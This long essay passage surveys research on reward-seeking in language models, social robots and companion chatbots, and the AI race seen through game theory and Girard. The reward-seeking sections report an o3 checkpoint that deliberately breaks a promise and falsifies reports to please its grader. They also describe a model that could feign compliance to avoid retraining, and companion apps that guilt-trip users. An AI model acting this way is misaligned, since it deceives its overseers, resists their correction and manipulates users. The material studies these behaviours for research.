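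Following hints is more a habit than a goal. Researchers worry more about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. The post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model of training to examine when reward-seeking would win out over ordinary skill. Suppose one answer in a thousand is reward-seeking and receives an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.4. If there is only one kind of task, nearly all the training goes to ordinary answers, which may reach 0.6 before reward-seeking spreads, removing its advantage. With a hundred kinds of task, ordinary skills may have to be learned separately for each, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward carries over, so training on all hundred strengthens it.

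The post therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety it needs to win out. *Physics of RL* finds that the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. The model's author calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that every answer is either reward-seeking or not. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also carries over from task to task. Variety favours anything generally useful, and pleasing the grader is only one possible example.

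Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, treats the question more generally. Its "trait selection decomposition" measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on various training pipelines and models. Like the Price equation, the framework can help explain where a goal could come from. But it applies equally to a punctuation habit, so it can't establish that any particular trait is a goal, and it has no term for whether anything matters to the model.

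### Dropping a flare in front of a language model

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a program that learned to steer a boat in circles in a racing game. The circles earned points, but the program had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might write honest code only because it expects a grader to catch cheats. It would be seeking reward while behaving exactly as its developers intended, so nobody could distinguish it from an honest model by reading the code it writes.

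To test whether a model follows its grader or its users, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained one copy of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In these documents, the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and the users prefer single ones. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use more double quotation marks than the second. If it follows the users, the first copy will use fewer, and if it ignores both, the copies will behave alike. The researchers taught the preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt because a capable model may take such a statement for a test and choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of.

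The researchers first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model meant to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attributed to its training rather than to the test.

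They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as the run went on, though the growth was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. The checkpoints changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, so they had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

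The most striking test is about honesty instead of quotation marks. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model can finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these are reversed.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
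|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after seeing documents that favoured finishing the task, so it already behaved like a model that expects to be graded on results. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but reasons that the grader will run tests that an unfinished task would fail. It then decides to make the promise and break it.

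The late checkpoint's behaviour changed when the supposed facts about the grader changed. This is good evidence that it behaves as if it pursued the grader's approval, and better evidence than the transcript alone. It is also some evidence about where that apparent goal came from. OpenAI built the grader, but presumably wanted working code and used the grader's approval as a sign of it, as the missile's engineers used heat as a sign of a plane.

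One training run can't show how common this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), published the day after Apollo's framework, reported a failed replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of the relevant training, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues found similar variation among models that others had deliberately trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

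The test isn't designed to find out whether approval matters to the model. Under the paper's definition, a model is a reward-seeker whether it seeks approval as an end or as a means to something else, and the definition does not involve experience.

### A model that grades itself

Somebody else wrote the grader in the o3 run, but in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small language model graded itself. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, gave it no criteria, and used the number to train it. He ran this training 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order.

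All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One model professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to announce that its answer was a complete draft that deserved full marks. Small differences in early answers and ratings were apparently enough to send the runs in different directions. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, but it comes closer to Atlan's question than the o3 experiment does, because nobody chose what the model would reward. The models supplied the content of their goals, but the pressure to pursue them came from the procedure Zhong chose, which turned high ratings into habits.

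The experiment also shows that a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of whether anything matters to it, because 600 steps of training can reverse them. Before training, the model always answered that it had no feelings, was not conscious and was not suffering. Afterwards, many of the trained versions answered that they had feelings or were conscious, and a few answered that they were suffering. But many of them also answered yes to any question.

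### When would the goal be the machine's own, and would that make it more dangerous?

A machine's goal can usefully be called its own if the machine finds new ways to reach it when somebody blocks the old ones, the developers' instructions and grader don't determine what it is, and the machine keeps pursuing it after the original reward has gone. The late o3 checkpoint partly meets the first condition, since it changed its behaviour to suit whatever the grader was supposed to reward. It probably doesn't meet the other two, because its apparent goal stayed close to what the training rewarded, and a model that seeks a grader's approval has nothing definite to pursue when there is no grader. Zhong's models come closer to meeting the second condition, because identical instructions led to different results, but a model can rate itself highly and repeat its answer without any planning.

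None of these conditions requires that the goal matter to the machine. The enactive criterion is probably the best starting point for judging whether it does, since it at least concerns something a machine could lose, its own existence. But the criterion isn't sufficient, because a machine could keep itself in existence without experiencing anything. Whether a machine cares about its goals bears mainly on how people ought to treat it, rather than on how dangerous it is.

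The origin of a goal affects the risk, because developers who gave a machine its goal know what to check. A goal that arose in training may stay hidden as long as it leads to the right answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that competently seeks reward scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims, so the grader doesn't penalize it. Training against a particular misdeed may only teach such a model what graders reward in that setting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and adds that none of them is certain to arise, or even close to certain.

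A machine with no life to maintain could still have a reason of its own to resist being switched off, because self-preservation can be a means to another goal. The criterion might reassure an enactivist that it has none, but this follows only if self-preservation must come from metabolism. A model that pursues some other objective, and can work out that retraining would change that objective, has a reason to please its graders until they stop training the model. Højmark and colleagues describe this possibility, and their test can't distinguish it from a simple liking for approval. In an organism, goals follow from the need to stay alive. In such a machine, the need to preserve itself would follow from its goal, but people trying to correct it would meet the same resistance.

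## Artificial empathy: Dumouchel and Damiano on social robots, 2010s–2026

A researcher can find out whose approval a model pursues without learning whether approval matters to it. People who build social robots, which keep users company or coach them, face the same problem when a user asks whether her robot likes her. In *Emotions in Relation* (2020), the philosopher Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who co-founded CREA, propose that these builders replace the question "Can robots have emotions?" with "Can robots affectively coordinate with humans?"

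Dumouchel and Damiano began collaborating around 2007, when she came to Japan to work with him on empathy. In an interview (Huby and Ervas, 2025), Dumouchel recalls that a large government grant required a topic different from hers, so they invented one and named it "artificial empathy". For nearly two years they visited robotics laboratories about once a month. Dumouchel noticed that the engineers cited psychological theories in which an emotion is a private inner state, but built machines that only had to draw people into an exchange. Their book, *Living with Robots* (Dumouchel and Damiano, 2017), first came out in French in 2016.

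### Emotion as something two agents settle between them

Suppose Ruth and Tom have just started working together. Whether Ruth likes Tom depends partly on whether he likes her, and the reverse is also true. They settle the matter together through smiles, postures and tones of voice, mostly without noticing. Damiano and Dumouchel call this affective coordination, the process in which each agent's expression shapes the other's readiness to act.

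It comes before cooperation. Game theory explains how people with a common interest coordinate their actions, but assumes that they want to play together. For Damiano and Dumouchel, an emotion is a moment that stands out in this process, such as when the two reach a fixed point or their attitudes suddenly reverse.

A small invented model shows why a robot might be able to take part. Let r be Ruth's warmth towards Tom and t his warmth towards her:

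r = 2 + t/2

t = r/2

Ruth starts out friendly, and each responds to half of what the other shows. If r is Ruth's friendliness, substituting gives r = 2 + r/4, so she settles at about 2.7 and he at about 1.3. Dumouchel stresses that this differs from imitation because the two don't end up alike, as when one person likes another who doesn't like her back.

If we replace Tom with a stuffed toy, t is always 0 and Ruth stays at 2. If we replace him with a robot that detects her warmth and displays half as much, she reaches 2.7 again. The equations don't represent what Tom or the robot feels.

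Damiano and Dumouchel answer the objection that people can be sad alone by saying that "sad" is a relational property, like "taller than", which John can't have without somebody to compare him with. They add that the other person need not be the cause of the sadness, and that everyday language is no better a guide to emotions than to physics. It is legitimate to define "sadness" this way, but the definition doesn't remove the experience that people usually mean by the word. Dumouchel says that robots have no emotions. His question is therefore the right one for a care home that wants to know whether a robot will engage its residents, but answering it can't help anybody decide whether a machine could suffer.

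### What a substitute has to do

*Living with Robots* opens with a chapter on the "substitute", a robot that can stand in for a person in some role. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, a substitute has to start things itself as well as respond to people. For example, a good conversation partner sometimes changes the subject rather than just responding reliably, as an automatic door does.

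The robot first needs presence, which roboticists define as the user's sense of being with somebody. It also needs some autonomy, and according to a description of the book in *Tokyo Regional Living Robots*, it must be able to modify the rules of its exchanges with people. The book also discusses authority, which robots that train people recovering from strokes need because they can't help patients who ignore them.

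These demands are slightly at odds with the robots' purpose. In *Artificial Empathy*, a summary of their book, Damiano and Dumouchel write that designers typically want such robots to assist human carers, not replace them. A robot that can take the lead in a conversation could do either, and which it does may depend on the care home's budget.

Present social robots are still very limited. Kaspar, a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills, is only semi-autonomous, because a person or a computer controls what it does. In the laboratories, Dumouchel heard researchers explain a breakdown by saying that the robot didn't want to work that day. Damiano and Dumouchel concede that robots have a narrow range of expressions and actions, but they consider people's exchanges with them genuine, if limited, examples of affective coordination.

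### A seal without a world

The best-known social robot is Paro, which looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn child. It has five kinds of sensors, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal noises. Care homes use it where a live animal would be impractical, such as when twenty residents all want to stroke the same dog and could overwhelm it.

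Dumouchel says that Paro "has no world" because it has no interests beyond the person holding it. A dog watches a passing fly or runs after a stick, so a person and a dog can share an interest in the stick. In *Of Objects and Affect*, Dumouchel (2017) calls the relation with Paro "pure sociality", a relation with no object outside itself. Pure sociality is rare among people, and his main examples are violence and passionate love. The two neighbours in Girard's theory reach it when their rivalry makes them forget the house they both wanted.

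Dumouchel thinks such relations can be self-defeating, and advises designers to give robots an objective that they can pursue together with people. He describes Paro as "almost at the edge of being a glorified teddy bear". Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, apparently had the opposite aim. When asked about his next project, he said he wanted to build a robot with no purpose.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested almost exactly that comparison in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned whole homes at random, so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, residents got Paro for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks. In ten homes they got the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and in the other nine they got only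 their usual care. Nobody stayed to encourage the residents who had a seal to play with it.

The researchers coded videos of the residents and measured differences with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread among individuals. They treated 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| After ten weeks | Paro compared with the disabled seal | Paro compared with usual care |
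|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | No seal to look at |
| Talking | 0.29 more | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Many staff did not complete the ratings, so the last row is weak evidence. Novelty explains some of the early results. In the first week Paro gave residents clearly more pleasure than the disabled seal (0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer clear. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit. A few residents became angry, some because a session interrupted them or because somebody took Paro away.

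This modestly supports the theory of affective coordination. The two seals had the same fur and weight, so the extra looking and talking must have come from Paro's responses. But in the model of Ruth and Tom, a responsive partner also leaves a person warmer than a silent toy does. The residents showed no clear sign of that after ten weeks. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a care home with little money can use a soft toy, and that Paro should not replace time with staff.

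Later reviews add detail without changing this picture much. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people with dementia* covers four studies of Paro. In one, residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more, and the researchers advised against using Paro with very agitated people. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes a 2018 study in which armbands recorded larger drops in residents' step counts, both by day and at night. This could mean less restless wandering or just less exercise.

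### The charge of deception

The American sociologist Sherry Turkle, who studied how children and old people live with robots, thinks artificial empathy rests on a deception. She argues that robots press our "Darwinian buttons", such as the urge to nurture, creating an illusion of mutual care. She fears that people will come to prefer this illusion to other people's company, and wants to keep such machines out of human relationships altogether. She holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling", though she grants that simulated thinking may be thinking.

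Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) reply in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* that people can treat a thing as an agent without holding a false belief about it. A man who warns a friend borrowing his jigsaw that it is "a bit temperamental" is telling her to handle it with care, and doesn't think the saw has moods.

But the man knows what a saw is. The residents in the Paro trial averaged about 7 on a 30-point test of cognition, and some may well have taken the robot seal for an animal. Whether a robot deceives therefore depends on the user, which counts against both Turkle's general verdict and any general claim that robots do not deceive.

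Their second argument is that blanket condemnation of social robots offers no ethical guidance. Robots "will not go away", they write, and a critic who rejects all of them can't tell designers how to build a better one. She also can't distinguish morally between a robot that helps autistic children and a sex robot with a setting for rape, since both only simulate feelings. The maker of the sex robot could use her argument as a defence, because a simulated victim doesn't suffer.

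This is unfair to the critic. She can object to the sex robot because of what it may teach its owner, without supposing that the machine feels anything. Damiano and Dumouchel go further and hold that raping a robot is still rape. That is hard to reconcile with Dumouchel's remark in the interview that debates about robot rights are meaningless. A prediction that robots are here to stay also doesn't show that people should accept all of them.

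Dumouchel and Damiano's alternative, "synthetic ethics", is more persuasive than their attack. Philosophers would work with engineers from the start, watch how people behave with a particular robot, and write rules for that case, which could include a ban. One question is whether a robot can bring people together instead of isolating them.

### Chatbots, which have no body

Dumouchel defines a robot as a physical object that moves about and can change its surroundings, so he excludes phone apps. But his definition of affective coordination doesn't clearly require a body. If words alone can shift a person's readiness to act, a chatbot can take part too, and far more people use chatbots than robotic seals.

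*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned condition made no significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whatever their condition.

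Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use harms people. Everyone in it had a chatbot, so it also can't show how they would have fared without one. A chatbot's manner could still matter despite the null result, because these conditions varied the voice and the topic, not how hard the chatbot tried to befriend the user.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. The model became warmer when they added the pattern and colder when they subtracted it. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

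At first people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade this way. People were 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They felt less understood by the model over time, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a company that tunes a chatbot to be liked will also tend to make people attached to it.

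So a machine doesn't need a body to change what people are disposed to do. The study takes its theory from research on liking and wanting, which can diverge in addiction, but the results also fit Dumouchel's worry about pure sociality. The warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones. People assigned to discuss British policy, something outside their relationship with the model, found it more helpful and relied on it less than people who discussed their emotions.

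Using a companion chatbot does not inevitably lead to dependence. In a 21-day trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the trial and reports that the word games were more habit-forming. It also describes an audit in which five of six companion apps answered a user's goodbye with manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people talking longer.

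In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that kept expressing needs, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. This fully meets the definition of affective coordination, since his displays of need changed what she was ready to do. Her case is also a good reason not to treat successful coordination as a sign that a relationship is going well.

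Dependence also doesn't require deception. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI, but felt sad about venting to it because there seemed to be no one else. Turkle's charge of deception doesn't cover this case, and neither does the reply that nobody holds a false belief. Synthetic ethics does better, at least in principle, because a regulator could allow companion apps but forbid them from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

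### Weapons, moral machines and who decides

Dumouchel separates robots from chatbots for a political reason. Only a few people in one place can use Paro at a time, while millions use ChatGPT and search engines at once, which gives the companies that own these systems control over what people learn. He is surprised that so few people notice this when it happens in plain sight.

The contrast is sound, but it depends on how many machines run one program and who can change it, and has little to do with whether the machines have bodies. A manufacturer that can update a million companion robots overnight has the same kind of power as the owner of a chatbot.

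Dumouchel counts military robots as social robots because war is a social activity, but they lack what he and Damiano require of a substitute. A patient can argue with a robotic coach and change how the session goes, whereas a person targeted by an autonomous weapon has no part in setting the rules. Autonomous weapons also replace soldiers who could refuse to fire. A commander who orders a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd needs all of them to obey, and some may refuse. If a thousand weapons run one program, only the people who write and launch it can refuse.

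Some researchers hope to solve the problem by building moral machines, which would follow ethical rules. Damiano and Dumouchel don't dismiss the aim, but Dumouchel complains that talk of ethics often hides political decisions. Suppose an army programs a weapon to fire only if the expected civilian deaths are "proportionate" to the military gain. Somebody has to choose the numbers that define "proportionate". If the army calls the weapon ethical, that choice looks like a property of the machine, and it becomes harder to ask who made the choice and who could overrule them.

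Dumouchel prefers what engineers call joint cognitive systems, in which a person and a machine share information and the person can tell what the machine will do next and how to stop it. His example of the opposite is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down when a sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. He says the pilots couldn't override it, which is not quite right. They had a switch that cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing had left the software out of their manual, and they lacked the knowledge to use the switch in time, which is the situation Wiener had feared.

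Better design would help those pilots, and Dumouchel argues that it would also help workers, because a joint system needs their skills and full automation does not. It would do less for the people an army targets, because a soldier who fully understands a weapon and can stop it at any moment may still choose to let it fire.

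## Is the AI race a case of mimetic rivalry? 2023–2026

People who could stop building a machine may carry on because their rivals are building one too. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research. Ill Will's *end of technics* quotes their claim that AI companies were "locked in an out-of-control race". The companies did not pause, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

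Girard's theory of mimetic desire would explain how the AI race starts. Each company or country wants advanced AI because the others want it, and every rival's effort confirms that the prize is worth having. The rivals copy one another until they are hard to tell apart. Dupuy's concept of self-transcendence would explain why the people in charge eventually speak of the race as a force that none of them can stop, although it consists only of what they do.

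### Who has applied Girard to AI

Most writers who apply Girard to AI focus on subjects other than the AI race, so a mimetic account of the race has to be pieced together from their work. Freund's *The Age of the Algorithmic Society* (2023) is about users, whose desires imitate what a recommendation algorithm shows them. In his example of rivalry, two office workers, Alice and Bob, both want to rise like their supervisor, until their colleagues blame Alice for the tension and exclude her. He does not extend the example to the companies that build the algorithms. RealClearBooks' *Mimetic Apocalypse* (2023) traces prophecies about AI and threats of nuclear war to mimetic desire, and *The Mimetic Intelligence Trap* applies the theory to competition and strategy in general. *Computational scapegoats* connects the desire to build AI to a human sense of lack, and notes that Girard has influenced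 parts of the AI community. The closest thing to a theory of the race is a remark in First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* that AI speeds up comparison and so gives nations and institutions more occasion to envy one another.

Dupuy and Dumouchel each wrote a chapter for Goodhart and Ryba's *Desiring Machines* (2025), a collection on Girard and AI. Dupuy's is about the philosophical foundations of mimetic theory and cognitive science, and Dumouchel's is about machines that people desire and machines that desire. None of the book's 39 chapter titles mentions an AI race. In his interview with Huby and Ervas, Dumouchel applies mimetic theory to systems that recommend book B to people who bought book A. He also compares the theory to gravitation, which a builder must account for but which doesn't explain everything about a house. He says that how much imitation matters in a given case is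 an empirical question. This should apply to the AI race too.

### Thiel's argument against slowing down

The investor Peter Thiel is a long-time reader of Girard. WIRED's *Bad Algorithms Didn’t Break Democracy* (2020) quotes him as writing that mimesis "pushes people into escalating rivalry". But he has used Girard mainly to argue against people who want to slow AI down.

The magazine First Things describes Thiel's argument, which he made in lectures that somebody secretly recorded and The Guardian published. Girard thought that once sacrifice no longer keeps the peace, frightened people may accept a false peace from anyone who promises them safety. Thiel fears that a world government could gain power this way by pointing to dangers such as AI, and he says the modern world must choose between "Antichrist or Armageddon". On this view, calls to halt AI are symptoms of a spiritual crisis. First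 Things adds that envious people seek relief by suppressing their rivals.

Thiel has a point about power, since an authority able to stop AI development everywhere could do much else. But the choice he presents leaves out limited agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and inspect each other's bases, without submitting to a world government. Someone who wants to stop a rival out of envy can also still be right that AI is dangerous. If anything, Girard's theory fits the racers better, because they pursue what their rivals pursue. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* accuses Thiel of selectively twisting Girard's concepts, whereas First Things considers him a faithful reader of Girard.

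### A race that needs no imitation

Two rivals can race even if neither has copied a desire from the other. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets benefits worth 50. If at least one races and the AI stays under control, the winner gets 100 and the loser 0. When both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the AI escapes control, both get −100. With a 10 per cent risk of losing control, a company that races alone can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.

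The table gives what A can expect:

| Risk of disaster if anyone races | Only A races | Both pause | Both race | Only B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 80 | 50 | 35 | −10 |
| 40 per cent | 20 | 50 | −10 | −40 |
| 40 per cent with one racer, 70 per cent with two | 20 | 50 | −55 | −40 |

At a risk of 10 per cent, A does better by racing whether B pauses (80 against 50) or races (35 against −10). B is in the same position, so both race and get 35, although both would prefer the 50 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

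At a 40 per cent risk, racing is a mistake even for a company that is sure to finish first, since it can expect 20 instead of the 50 it would get if both paused. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But A should still race if it expects B to, because it can expect −10 if it races and −40 if it pauses. If competing makes both companies hurry and raises the risk to 70 per cent, A should pause whatever B does.

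The numbers are invented, but real disputes about the race are about the same quantities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that the case for racing assumes a prize that gives the winner a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a rival who is racing or likely to race. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that governments also assume, without saying so, that whoever builds the AI will control it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that a winner could keep the prize, because rivals soon copy any advance. If the loser could copy enough to get 40 and leave the winner 60, a lone racer facing a 10 per cent risk could expect only 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44, which is worse than a joint pause even though the technology is fairly safe.

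A grimmer article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each fears the other's victory more. Racing makes sense if losing is about as bad as disaster. If losing also counts as −100 in the last row of the table, then when B races, A can expect −70 from racing and −100 from pausing, so A races too.

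Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had built a model around this fear in their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In a simple version, two teams have random skills between 0 and 1, which nobody knows. Each team chooses a safety level s, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher skill minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

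Suppose both teams choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount d. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut costs it d, for an average loss of d/2. But the cut also raises its chance of winning by about d. Each victory it takes from its rival this way is worth e·s to it, so it gains d·e·s. The loss and the gain balance when

s = 1/(2e)

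When e is 0.5 or lower, both teams choose full safety. When e is 1, meaning a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time.

The model takes enmity as given, and Girard may help explain it. Rivals obsessed with each other would find defeat harder to bear, which raises e. Mimetic rivalry could therefore make a race much more dangerous even if it didn't start the race. A government might also have rational reasons for a high e, for example if it expects the winner to conquer the loser.

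### Is the race partly a story?

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. Companies can build AI as fast as possible even if their situation does not reward speed, just as chess champions can play hard at chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The difference matters because people cite the race to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss any attempt at coordination. Grace compares the companies to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

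Girard would probably have liked this picture, since each city wants a horse mainly because the others do. But people can race against their own interest for reasons other than imitation. They may think the risk is 10 per cent when it is 40. An executive may gain from a race that is bad for her company or country. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stories about an arms race justify huge investments and help private companies shape the rules that govern them. Showing that the race is a mistake is therefore consistent with the mimetic account but does not establish it.

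Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race may help create one. They see no finish line in AI comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because of what it leads people to do. Each country's investment looks to the other like a threat, so the other invests more, and both then have evidence that the race is real.

The middle row of the table shows how this can work. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will race. A can expect 20(1 − q) − 10q = 20 − 30q from racing and 50(1 − q) − 40q = 50 − 90q from pausing, so racing is better when q is above one half. If politicians persuade each side that the other is probably racing, both will race, which will make the politicians' claim true. In 2024, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an official American commission on relations with China recommended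 a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for human-level AI. A Chinese official who read the recommendation had good reason to raise his value of q.

"Both race" and "both pause" are fixed points here, like "all leave" and "all stay" for the depositors. Each side values the prize the same in either case, and only its beliefs about the other side differ. A race that begins this way supports Dupuy's part of the account and not Girard's, because the rivals create something that each faces as an outside force, but neither has copied a desire.

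Some AI developers speak as if an outside force were driving the race. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and finds that both men make the arrival of human-level AI look like the natural course of history. Altman writes that people "figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips, and so came to build AI. By starting with sand, he makes a long series of choices look like one natural process. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that the people who call superintelligence inevitable also present themselves as the only ones who can make it safe.

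People would talk this way if they had mistaken their own work for fate, but they might also talk this way to investors. A company director who says she can't stop the race may be right, because in the first row of the table no company can stop it alone. She would be wrong only if she said that all the companies together couldn't stop it.

### Would the desire cool if a rival dropped out?

If companies want AI because their rivals do, the prize should lose some of its appeal when a rival gives up. On the payoff account, however, A would keep racing in the first row after B stopped, since 80 is more than 50, though it might take more care with nobody close behind. In the second row, A would stop on both accounts, so we could distinguish them only if a rival withdrew from a race for a valuable and fairly safe prize.

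None of the leading AI companies has given up the race, so there has been no such test. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else kept working, which counts somewhat against the mimetic account. A follower of Girard could reply that the Soviet Union had already replaced Germany as the rival. But if a replacement is always available, it is hard to see what would refute the theory.

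### Do the rivals grow alike?

AI companies copy one another's methods. Arbel and Tokson note that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could now see that the approach was effective, and within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own.

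AI companies imitate each other on a vast scale, but a company that wanted AI for independent reasons would also copy whatever works. Girard's theory requires the rivals' aims to converge, and the best evidence that they do is how the main companies began. According to *defection logic in the ai arms race*, OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic's out of distrust of OpenAI. Both groups said they were acting to make AI safer, and both added a well-funded competitor to the race. They look very much like the rivals Girard describes, who become more alike as they try harder to differ.

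The same essay, however, explains the founders' choice by a calculation, "if I don't build it, someone else will". Somebody who believes this and trusts herself to be more careful than the others has a reason to start a company even if she doesn't envy them. Anthropic's founders had also been building language models at OpenAI before they left, so they didn't get the wish to build them from a rival company, though they may have got it from colleagues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model shows why new companies are dangerous without assuming envy. With n teams, the formula becomes s = 1/(ne), so if e is 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds.

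The rivals still differ in how they release their models. Chinese companies compete largely by releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. The Internet Governance Project's *colliding ai governance narratives* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI released the largest open model yet, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The leading American companies don't release their best models for download. Payoffs explain this difference well enough, since a company that is behind can win customers by giving away what the leader sells. Girard's theory can also explain it, because he expected rivals to insist on their differences, but since the theory fits both convergence and divergence, neither is strong evidence for it.

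### Would a verified agreement end the race?

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma should accept a joint pause if each can check that the other is keeping to it, since both prefer 50 to 35. Mimetic rivals might refuse because each wants to be ahead and a pause would leave them level, or they might sign and then compete over something else.

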